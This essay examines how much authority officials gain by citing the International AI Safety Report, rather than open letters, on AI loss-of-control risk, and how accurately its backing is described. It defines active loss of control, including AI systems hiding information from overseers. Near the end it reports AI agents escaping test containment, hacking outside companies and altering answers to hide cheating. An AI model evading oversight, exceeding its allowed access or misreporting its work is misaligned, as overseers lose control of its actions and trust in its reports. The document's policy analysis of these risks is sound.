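# Citing the International AI Safety Report on loss-of-control risk: how much authority it gives officials

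## The Report and the problem it might solve for officials

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of scientific assessments of what advanced artificial intelligence systems can do, what risks they carry, and how people can manage those risks. It grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Experts nominated by governments and international bodies comment on the drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide the wording. The Report does not recommend policies.

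An official may want to raise, in a briefing or a speech, the possibility that humans will lose control of AI systems, and may want a source to cite if colleagues are skeptical. Campaigners offer open letters, which are short public statements that individuals sign to show agreement. The Report is a different kind of document, and the question is whether citing it is safer for an official than citing a letter.

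### What the terms mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform many different kinds of task. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, image and video generators, software that steers robots, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human oversight. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, also qualifies because researchers can adapt it to many jobs. The term does not cover a program that only plays chess or only reads number plates.

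Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, reserving it for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A trading program that malfunctions for ten minutes before an engineer switches it off doesn't meet this definition, even if the failure is expensive, because there was a clear way to regain control. An AI system that a criminal directs to attack a hospital doesn't meet it either, because the criminal is in control.

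The House of Lords Library, which writes background briefings for members of Britain's upper house, took its account of how loss of control might happen from the Report's 2025 edition. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight, which can happen without the system rebelling. The system's decisions may be too fast or too opaque to check, staff may trust it too much, or competition may push an organisation to automate more than it can supervise. For example, a welfare office might approve whatever its software recommends for years, until nobody left on the staff knows how to decide a case.

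In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by hiding information from the people who oversee them. Someone could deliberately build a system to do this, or it could result from misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, and some argue that the worst cases could threaten human survival. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems were not yet capable of it.

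### Why an official might keep quiet

Most people first encountered the idea of losing control of AI in films, so an official who raises it in a meeting about budgets or border security risks sounding unserious. That may hurt the official's career, which is a plausible worry but not an established fact. Documented cases of officials who suffered professionally for raising loss of control are hard to find, and those who decide to say nothing leave no record of it. The fear of sounding like science fiction is much easier to show, because a very senior official has dealt with it in public.

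At MI5's headquarters on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) dealt first with terrorism and then with Russia, Iran and China. McCallum introduced AI near the end as "one last risk I can't ignore". He began with familiar uses of AI: terrorists seeking help with propaganda and weapons research, states manipulating elections, and MI5's own teams searching many images for the one with a gun in it.

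He only then asked his audience to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Even as head of an intelligence agency, he surrounded the phrase with disclaimers, which the House of Lords Library reproduces in full. "Given the risk of hype and scaremongering, I will choose my words carefully," he said. He explained that he was not predicting Hollywood plots and was broadly an optimist about technology. He added that AI might never "mean" anyone harm, but that ignoring the harm it could do would be reckless.

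Despite the padding, an Insurance Journal (2025) story dated the next day brought up the "Terminator" films, in which a self-aware AI system tries to wipe out humanity, before quoting McCallum's warning.

McCallum cited no study or report, although the first full edition of the Report had been out since January. He could do without one because, as head of MI5, he had the authority of his office. He added to that authority by naming GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems. The public would expect both to be thinking about the same problem.

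Other people could then rely on that authority. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's warning in a question he put down for debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. A policy adviser several grades below a minister cannot speak as McCallum did, but can follow Lord Fairfax's example and cite a source that superiors and critics already accept. The protection this gives can fairly be called "cover", because anyone who wants to ridicule the adviser has to ridicule the source as well.

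### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

Before the Report existed, governments had already warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the declaration they issued at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, as the House of Lords Library records. An official who raises the subject is therefore returning to a concern that a large group of governments, including China and the United States, had put in writing.

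The summit's chair announced the Report the next day. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries represented had "agreed to support" its development, and Britain, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it. He and his team would summarise existing research without producing new material, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit. Britain would provide the secretariat, the staff who support the chair and the panel.

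Anyone who cites the Report should keep to that wording, because later descriptions claim more. In a January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government described the Report as "mandated by more than 30 countries". The House of Lords Library says that the 30 countries at the summit commissioned it. The list attached to the 2023 statement contains 29 states and the European Union. Saying that Britain commissioned the Report and the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support it is less impressive but harder to attack.

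The name has changed along the way, which can trip up a reader who is following references. The 2023 announcement concerned a "State of the Science" report. The interim edition came out as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the present name has been in use since the first full edition. All of these belong to one series:

- May 2024, interim edition. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, presented the work of 75 experts in time for the AI Seoul Summit. Loss of control already had its own section, and the authors noted that researchers disputed how likely it was.
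- January 2025, first full edition. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, led 96 experts, and the team published shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. They added evidence gaps and a discussion of the main difficulties for policymakers.
- October 2025, First Key Update. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *First Key Update*, covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks. Bengio explained in the foreword that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".
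- November 2025, Second Key Update. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, turned to technical safeguards and to how companies and governments were managing risk.
- February 2026, second full edition. More than 100 experts contributed, and the organisers presented the result at the AI Impact Summit in India.

The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues confined it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Loss of control was one of thirteen risks with their own sections in the January 2025 edition and is one of eight in the 2026 edition.

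An official who wants to cite the Report on loss of control may welcome its focus on frontier risks. But choosing that focus was a judgement about what deserves governments' attention, and a critic who cares more about biased hiring software can reasonably object to it.

### Three questions to ask of a source

Before citing any source on loss-of-control risk, an official needs to know who backs it, what it actually says, and whether the citation will withstand hostile criticism.

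A report can meet one of an official's needs and not another. Hundreds of distinguished names are little help if the passage the official needs is heavily hedged or missing. An accurate quotation from respected people can still fail to persuade a committee if the evidence behind it is a year old and the technology has since changed.

Scholars who study scientific assessments have a related distinction, and they have tested it on many more cases than are yet available for AI. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) asked why decision makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest. They studied water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that information needs three qualities to be used.

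Credibility is whether people see the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Relevance, which the authors call salience, is whether it bears on a choice the decision maker faces and arrives in time to affect it. Legitimacy is whether people regard the process behind it as unbiased and fair to those with a stake in the outcome. The argument reached a wider readership the following year in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). It is still in use, and Oliver and Pearce draw on it in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, written for the British Academy, to explain which evidence policymakers take up.

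Cash and colleagues found that a surplus of one quality does not make up for a shortage of another. Their example of credibility without relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review intended mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments had little interest in the assessors' questions. The review had no bearing on the decisions they were making, and they largely ignored it.

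Asking who stands behind a source tests both its credibility and its legitimacy, because people who cannot check the science themselves judge it by who took part and how the organisers ran the process. Asking what the source says mainly tests its relevance. A general chapter on AI risk is of little use to an official who has to decide whether a particular system may operate without supervision. Critics can challenge a source's credibility, legitimacy or relevance. Opponents of an assessment tend to play up uncertainty and disagreement among experts, as Cash and colleagues point out, and there is plenty of both on loss of control.

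Cash and colleagues studied whether information gets used, not whether it protects the person who cites it, so their research applies only partly to cover. But they observed that credibility, relevance and legitimacy are judgements an audience makes, and people are readier to accept a source that others have already accepted. Cover works in much the same way, so the amount a source provides will vary with the audience. A chief scientific adviser may accept without discussion a document that the minister's political staff have never heard of.

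## Choosing between an open letter and a commissioned assessment

People who sign an open letter say that they agree with a short text. They don't have to explain why, and two people can sign for different reasons. An official who cites the letter can show that certain named people hold a view. That may be just what a skeptical minister needs to hear, but it doesn't establish that the view is right.

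The people behind an assessment vouch for a review of evidence. In the Report's case, the British government published the basic rules before the writers had produced any chapters. Reviewers can still misjudge research, but a skeptic can look up the studies they relied on and dispute them, which isn't possible with a signature. A letter is the quicker way to show a minister who holds a view, but an official needs an assessment to explain how those people know.

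### The letters of 2023 and 2024

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk, and the total has since reached 31,810, but no leading laboratory paused.

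The letter raises loss of control in a rhetorical question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" An official can't cite a question as a finding. The letter's first footnote lists twelve books and papers to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks, including a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's release, the four published a rebuttal, objecting that the campaigners were preoccupied with imaginary future minds and were neglecting the harm companies were already doing with existing systems. Anyone who relies on a letter's footnotes should first check whether the cited researchers agree with the letter.

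Other critics took the letter for an attack on all AI research. The institute's staff replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they wanted to halt only the training of models larger than GPT-4, and that research and existing products could continue. A note at the top of the page said their answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories. This is a general difficulty with open letters, because no one has the authority to explain the text on behalf of everyone who signed it.

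Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no more specific request. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release, 30 May. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two winners of the Turing Award for work on neural networks (Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio), and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

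The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. Its organisers hoped that a short statement would remove this obstacle and make it common knowledge that many experts shared the worry. In effect, they wanted to give cover to people like an official who is afraid of sounding sensational.

But the sentence doesn't mention control. Someone could sign it because they fear terrorists will use AI to design a virus, a scenario in which people control the AI throughout. An official who cites it as expert opinion on loss of control is overstating what it says, and a careful opponent will notice.

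Critics also asked about motives. IT Brew (2023) remarked that the list read like a who's who of the corporate leaders building the technology they were warning against. It also noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was missing from it. The Center recorded that leaders from Meta had not signed. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, responded in advance to the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, arguing that governments and companies had to tackle misinformation and malicious use as well as prepare for the larger threat.

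A lesser-known statement is closer to what an official would need. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of scientists wrote that "loss of human control or malicious use" of AI systems could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. They wanted countries to set up authorities that respond to AI incidents and, eventually, an international body. The scientists named loss of control, but they joined it to misuse with an "or" and didn't say how likely they thought either was.

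### From red lines to pacing

The next large campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, was aimed at diplomats. Organisers from the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Red lines are things that AI systems must never do or be used for. The signatories urged governments to agree on them, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at the largest AI companies. The organisers now list more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Bengio signed as chair of the Report.

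The signatories repeated a warning from "many experts" that people will find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control of AI in the coming years. They didn't specify which red lines governments should draw. The organisers offer examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but explain that the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line. This vagueness probably helped them get a former president of Colombia, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the protest group PauseAI to sign the same text. It also means that an official who cites the call can't tell a committee what the signatories want to prohibit. From January 2027, the deadline for the call's demand will also have passed.

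On 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's website now shows 134,015 signatories.

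The organisers were proudest of the range of signatories. They included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. That range makes the list hard to dismiss as partisan, but it also makes the list easy to mock. In Spain, Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, compared prohibiting superintelligence to prohibiting rain in Galicia, one of the wettest parts of the country.

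Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, defended it as a request for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That's a reasonable reading of the two conditions, but the text uses the word "prohibition", and an official who cites it will have to explain the difference to people who have read only the headline.

Campaign material also needs checking because it can overstate poll results. The institute released a poll with the statement in which 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who don't support the status quo may be undecided, or may want different rules without having any view on superintelligence. It is safer to cite the poll's finding that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence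 until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published their own open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 at the start of August.

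The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). They know more than almost anyone about these systems and were asking for a way to slow their own industry, so the suspicion that they were merely advertising is less plausible than it was in 2023. A cynic could still reply that an established company has little to lose if governments slow every company at once. OpenAI itself took a position similar to its employees'. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it accepted that the world might at some point need to pace AI advancement.

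The same Future of Life Institute newsletter called the OpenAI escape a loss-of-control incident. In the institute's account, OpenAI failed to notice the escape for several days. That is alarming, but the incident as described doesn't meet the Report's narrower definition. An official who draws on both campaign material and the Report can easily use "loss of control" in two senses in the same briefing.

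The most concrete of the letters came on 13 October 2026. Scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containment, which means keeping a model under test sealed off from outside networks (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents. LeCun again did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk.

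By then such appeals were arriving every few weeks. In September more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the top AI companies, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. Later that month, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper urging governments to act on automated AI research, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Many of the same famous names appear on several of these texts. A minister's office that has already received several may not read the next one closely.

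### How each source holds up under questioning

The signatories of these letters chose themselves by agreeing, and an official who cites one to a committee would have to admit this if a hostile member asked how they were chosen. People who disagreed are missing, so even a very long list can't show what share of a field holds the view. The other side can also collect names, and an official who relies on a count of signatures has no good reply to an opponent with a different count. Willison describes how, in the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*, another group published a letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

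Contributors to the Report didn't have to agree with a statement about extinction to take part. Their selection wasn't necessarily neutral, but an official who cites the Report can describe a process in which people who disagreed had a chance to object.

An open letter and the Report differ most in how they treat dissent. When the committee member points out that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the whole idea, an official who cited a letter has to explain why it doesn't mention any such disagreement. An official who cited the Report can answer that the Report acknowledges the dispute.

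A civil servant who cites an open letter may also appear to endorse its demands, such as a call for a prohibition. The October 2026 letter argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. A month earlier, as Reuters noted, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House that consisted of voluntary commitments and had no formal means of enforcement. An American official who cited the letter would have been citing a criticism of the administration's own policy. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said four days before the letter came out that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her staff could hardly have circulated the letter's call for a new international body without seeming to contradict her.

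The Report is policy-neutral, so an official can cite it without taking sides on a pause or a treaty. But it doesn't recommend what the government should do about the risk, so the official has to get that advice from another source.

The Report gives officials this protection, but its message is harder to convey clearly. With the 2023 statement, they could say in one sentence that the heads of the three leading AI companies considered reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and everyone would understand. The Report's narrow definitions and caveats are a strength, but they are hard to fit into a speech. An official who quotes only the alarming parts can expect an opponent to read out the rest.

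Letters are also faster. Scientists can publish one within weeks of an incident, whereas the evidence in the Report's current edition dates from before December 2025 and so doesn't cover the escapes of summer 2026. A critic who knows the recent news may find the Report complacent.

An official who wants to establish that loss of control is a subject for serious people is safer citing the Report first. A hostile questioner will find it harder to attack, because the Report already concedes most of the objections such a person would raise. A letter is useful as a second source, for the narrower point that particular people hold particular views. For example, the official can say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signed a statement asking for the means to slow AI development, which is true whether or not the listener agrees with him. The letter cited for this purpose should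 mention control in its text, and the most famous one does not.

### Whether expert agreement changes minds

All this assumes that an audience cares what experts or institutions think. Psychologists have tested this many times, mostly with messages to the general public about climate change.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. In a typical experiment, some participants read that nearly all scientists in a field agree on something, others read an unrelated text, and the researchers compare the two groups' opinions. The messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but moved their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12.

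## Checking who stands behind the Report's text

An official gains little by exaggerating who supports the Report, because telling people that experts agree shifts their own beliefs only slightly. Exaggerating can also backfire. If an official tells a committee that thirty governments endorse the findings on loss of control, a hostile member can show from the Report's opening pages alone that this is false.

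### Who decides the wording

The rules for the first edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of "principles and procedures" dated 1 February 2024. They laid out the work roughly as follows:

1. Bengio, as Chair, sets the scope and appoints the writers, along with senior advisers to guide them. The secretariat can suggest names, but the choice is his.
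2. Each government that attended the Bletchley Park summit nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, and the United Nations adds another.
3. The Panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts, with Bengio running the meetings.
4. The secretariat gathers the comments and coordinates the edits. Together with Bengio it tries to bring the Panel to a consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides.
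5. Panel members receive a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments have no vote at any stage. A nominee who dislikes a sentence can argue against it and record an objection, but can't stop Bengio from printing it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

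An official can cite the passage on loss of control knowing that no government could weaken it to suit its own policy. But governments haven't accepted the passage either, so a minister isn't committed to it, even if their country nominated a Panel member.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, listed the Chair's full editorial control among the limitations of the process. They also objected that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and that the few dozen countries involved were mostly rich. Despite their concern about the Chair's control, they wanted independent scientists to keep leading a yearly assessment of advanced AI, because policymakers who take part in drafting can slow the work and dilute the findings.

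The British government gives a different account of the rules' origin. According to its *International AI Safety Report 2025* web page, the Chair and the Panel agreed on the rules. Both accounts could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the Panel accepted them later. An official would be unwise to claim that thirty governments negotiated them.

A defender of the Report also can't dismiss Pouget and colleagues as hostile outsiders, because some of them worked on it. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's two dozen authors, was also one of the Report's writers. Claire Dennis, who led the paper with Hadrien Pouget, is listed in the secretariat of the Report's January 2025 edition.

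### What governs the second edition

The 2024 procedures covered only the interim edition and the first full edition, and the government intended to review them before any further report. It is unclear whether it did. The change log on its web page about the rules for Bengio's reports shows only one change up to July 2025, a new list of Panel members. The page mentions the second edition and still describes the right to record a dissenting view, so British officials may have kept using the old rules.

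Anyone citing the 2026 edition should therefore rely on its own description of the process. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the Chair consider everyone's comments and use them "where appropriate".

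That description is less detailed than the 2024 rules. It doesn't mention a right to record dissent, or what happens when the Panel can't agree. It also gives the Panel the same role as the other reviewers, so the German government's nominee and Meta comment at the same stage. An official who tells a committee that any country could have had its objection printed in the 2026 edition is relying on a rule that may have lapsed.

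The Report's wording varies even on who controls its text. Bengio and colleagues write that the "independent writing team" had full discretion under the Chair's leadership, and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. The abstract of the same edition is less precise, and a reader could take it to mean that all of the more than 100 contributors, including Panel members, shared this discretion. The better account to cite is that Bengio and his writers decided the wording, which also fits the 2024 rules.

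### The Irish objection

The interim edition of May 2024 contains the clearest example of the dissent procedure. Near the end, under the heading "Differing views", Bengio printed two notes from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. None of the other 31 Panel members had a note there.

In his first note, Seoighe called the tone "excessively negative". The writers had acknowledged that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought their language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He worried that this would weaken the Report's effect on policymakers. Officials keep quiet about loss of control because of the same worry, which Seoighe raised from inside the process.

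In the second note he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and to discuss regulation alongside technical remedies. He also said the lack of attention to human rights assessments, which an organisation carries out before it builds or deploys a system, was a significant omission.

Seoighe seems to have got at least part of what he asked for. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he said he had acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. He said the Irish side had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights, and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with the objection in later versions. One of the experts he had brought in, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, joined the senior advisers. On tone, he now described the job as asking what could go wrong, which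 suggests that he had come to accept a document about risks.

An opponent may still cite the 2024 note as evidence that the Report is alarmist. The official can answer that Seoighe objected to the general tone and didn't single out loss of control, that he was commenting on an interim edition, and that Bengio published the complaint. Ireland did not reject the Report, but Seoighe's concerns aren't settled for good, because the narrower 2026 edition leaves human rights and fairness largely to other assessments.

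The contents lists of the two full editions have no section for differing views, but this doesn't prove that every nominee agreed. They may have settled their differences in meetings or used footnotes, and some may have decided that a formal objection wasn't worth the trouble. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his fellow contributors said they still disagreed "on several questions, minor and major".

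### What is wrong with "backed by 30 countries"

People often describe the Report as backed by 30 countries, and those who produce and promote it are partly to blame. A UK government press release from February 2024 quoted Bengio as promising that the countries behind the Bletchley declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". But the rules gave each country only a nominee and a chance to comment. Three months later, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described the interim edition as research "supported by over 30 nations".

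The word "backed" comes from the press release for the 2026 edition, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). There, the backing comes from an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A journalist in a hurry might shorten this to "backed by 30 countries", which leaves out the international organisations and implies that the countries themselves, rather than a panel of nominees, back the Report.

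The number is also wrong. The 2026 edition has 32 nominees, one each from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the United Nations. There were 30 countries in January 2025, but the United States declined to back the second edition. Governments can evidently choose to stay off the list, so the presence of the other 29 shows some goodwill towards the project, but this is much less than approval of the text.

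It also matters who the nominees are. The list of nominees for Bengio's second edition, as updated by the British government in July 2025, includes Canada's chief science adviser, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the chief technology officer of Sony and a Turkish ministry's director general for foreign relations. Some of these people could plausibly speak for their governments, but others plainly couldn't, and a government doesn't adopt a professor's opinions by nominating the professor.

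Members' tasks on the same list include promoting the findings in their own countries. An official who is nervous about citing the Report could look up the national nominee and invite that person to the briefing. In Britain this was Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. His presence might reassure a skeptical minister more than the backing of many foreign governments.

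Since the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio and his team have stated explicitly that the Panel "provided technical feedback only". Every edition also carries a disclaimer. Until 2025, it read that the text "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the supporting governments. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent", which allows that some of them may agree with the text.

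The author list can overstate the Panel's role in writing the Report. When Bengio and colleagues posted the 2026 edition as a research paper, they listed 92 authors, including all 32 Panel members. A reader could conclude that the nominees of China and Saudi Arabia helped write the chapter on loss of control, but their role on the Panel was to comment on a draft.

| Description of the 2026 edition | Accurate? | Why |
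|---|---|---|
| "Commissioned by the British government" | Yes | Britain commissioned Bengio, and the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support the work |
| "Written by independent experts" | Yes | Bengio and his writers had full discretion over the content |
| "Reviewed by experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN" | Yes | Panel members commented on a consolidated draft |
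| "Backed by 30 countries" | Misleading | The count is wrong, and it turns nominees into governments |
| "Endorsed by governments" | No | The disclaimer separates the text from the governments' views |
| "Agreed by 29 countries" | No | Governments had no vote on the text |
| "The consensus of 100 experts" | No | The disclaimer also covers individual contributors, who took part without having to agree with every finding |

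Officials can easily describe the Report's authorship accurately, and doing so protects them from embarrassment. Australia's industry department, for example, introduces the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues as "written by independent experts", and then names the Australian on the Panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

An official who needs a government's written support can find some in the forewords, which ministers signed. In the 2026 edition, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the Report an essential tool for policymakers, and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that global frameworks for managing AI risk were still immature. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, addressed loss of control more directly in the interim edition, listing "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control" as a concern. A civil servant in one of those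 countries can quote these forewords as endorsements of the project, but none of the ministers endorsed a particular finding.

### Britain's part in the work

The British government commissioned the Report, owns its copyright and supplies much of its staff. The 2026 edition has a serial number from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gives an address there for questions. Crown ownership doesn't make the text British policy. As copyright owner, the government releases the Report under an open licence, so anyone may copy long passages into a briefing as long as they acknowledge the source.

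The secretariat matters more for independence. In the 2026 edition it has nine people from AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, its staff advised on choosing writers and on making the text suitable for policy readers, and they handled the Panel's comments. A suspicious foreign diplomat could argue that coordinating the edits gives the secretariat some influence over the result. The Mila staff provide little check on the Chair, since one of the five works in Bengio's office.

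Bengio wrote in the forewords to both the interim and the 2025 editions that the British government had agreed the scientists should have "complete independence". This is the main public evidence of their independence, but it comes from Bengio, whose own independence is in question. Still, there is no sign that Britain has used its position to change a finding. The 2024 rules also forbade policy recommendations, so British officials could not openly use the Report to promote their own proposals.

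The British government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat only until they found a long-term international home for it. Pouget and colleagues had suggested the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes or the International Science Council. Two years after the first rules, AISI was still serving as the secretariat.

Old links to the 2025 edition can lead to a British government page with a notice that the publication "was withdrawn". The reason given is that the Report has moved to its own website, so the notice has no bearing on the findings. An opponent who sees the notice but misses the reason may think the findings were retracted.

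### Yoshua Bengio's other roles

Bengio, who has the final say over the Report, is also one of the world's best-known campaigners on AI risk. He signed the extinction statement and the red lines call, and he sponsored the Manhattan Declaration with Alondra Nelson, one of the Report's senior advisers. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* describes the ten-point declaration as an attempt to shape how AI develops. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, as Mila announced.

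Yoshua Bengio spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He told the members that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). "The dangers are real and imminent," he said. He named loss of control as one of three global threats, along with catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the same meeting, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

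Bengio then told governments how to respond, which the Report's authors may not do. He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. He also wanted compulsory liability insurance, and licences for the most advanced AI, as there are for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Stanciuc (2026) put the licences in the headline, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*. A week earlier, in an interview printed in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio had said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology.

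The 2026 edition, published seven months before the speech, contains nothing as blunt, least of all on active loss of control. The escapes of summer 2026, which happened in between, explain part of the difference. Bengio also conceded in the speech that the future "remains uncertain and debated". But he was speaking for himself in New York and didn't have to take anyone else's comments into account.

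A critic can use this to argue that an activist runs the Report. The charge has some force, since the 2024 rules let the Chair pick the writers and settle the wording. The best reply is that the Report would read more like the speech if Bengio had used it to spread his own opinions. It is more restrained, whether because of the reviewers, the other writers or his own idea of what an assessment is for.

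The official should keep Bengio's speech separate from the Report. "The Chair of the International AI Safety Report says the dangers are imminent" is true, but most listeners will take it as a finding of the Report. Someone who wants to cite the speech can introduce Bengio as a Turing Award winner and name the Report only when quoting from it.

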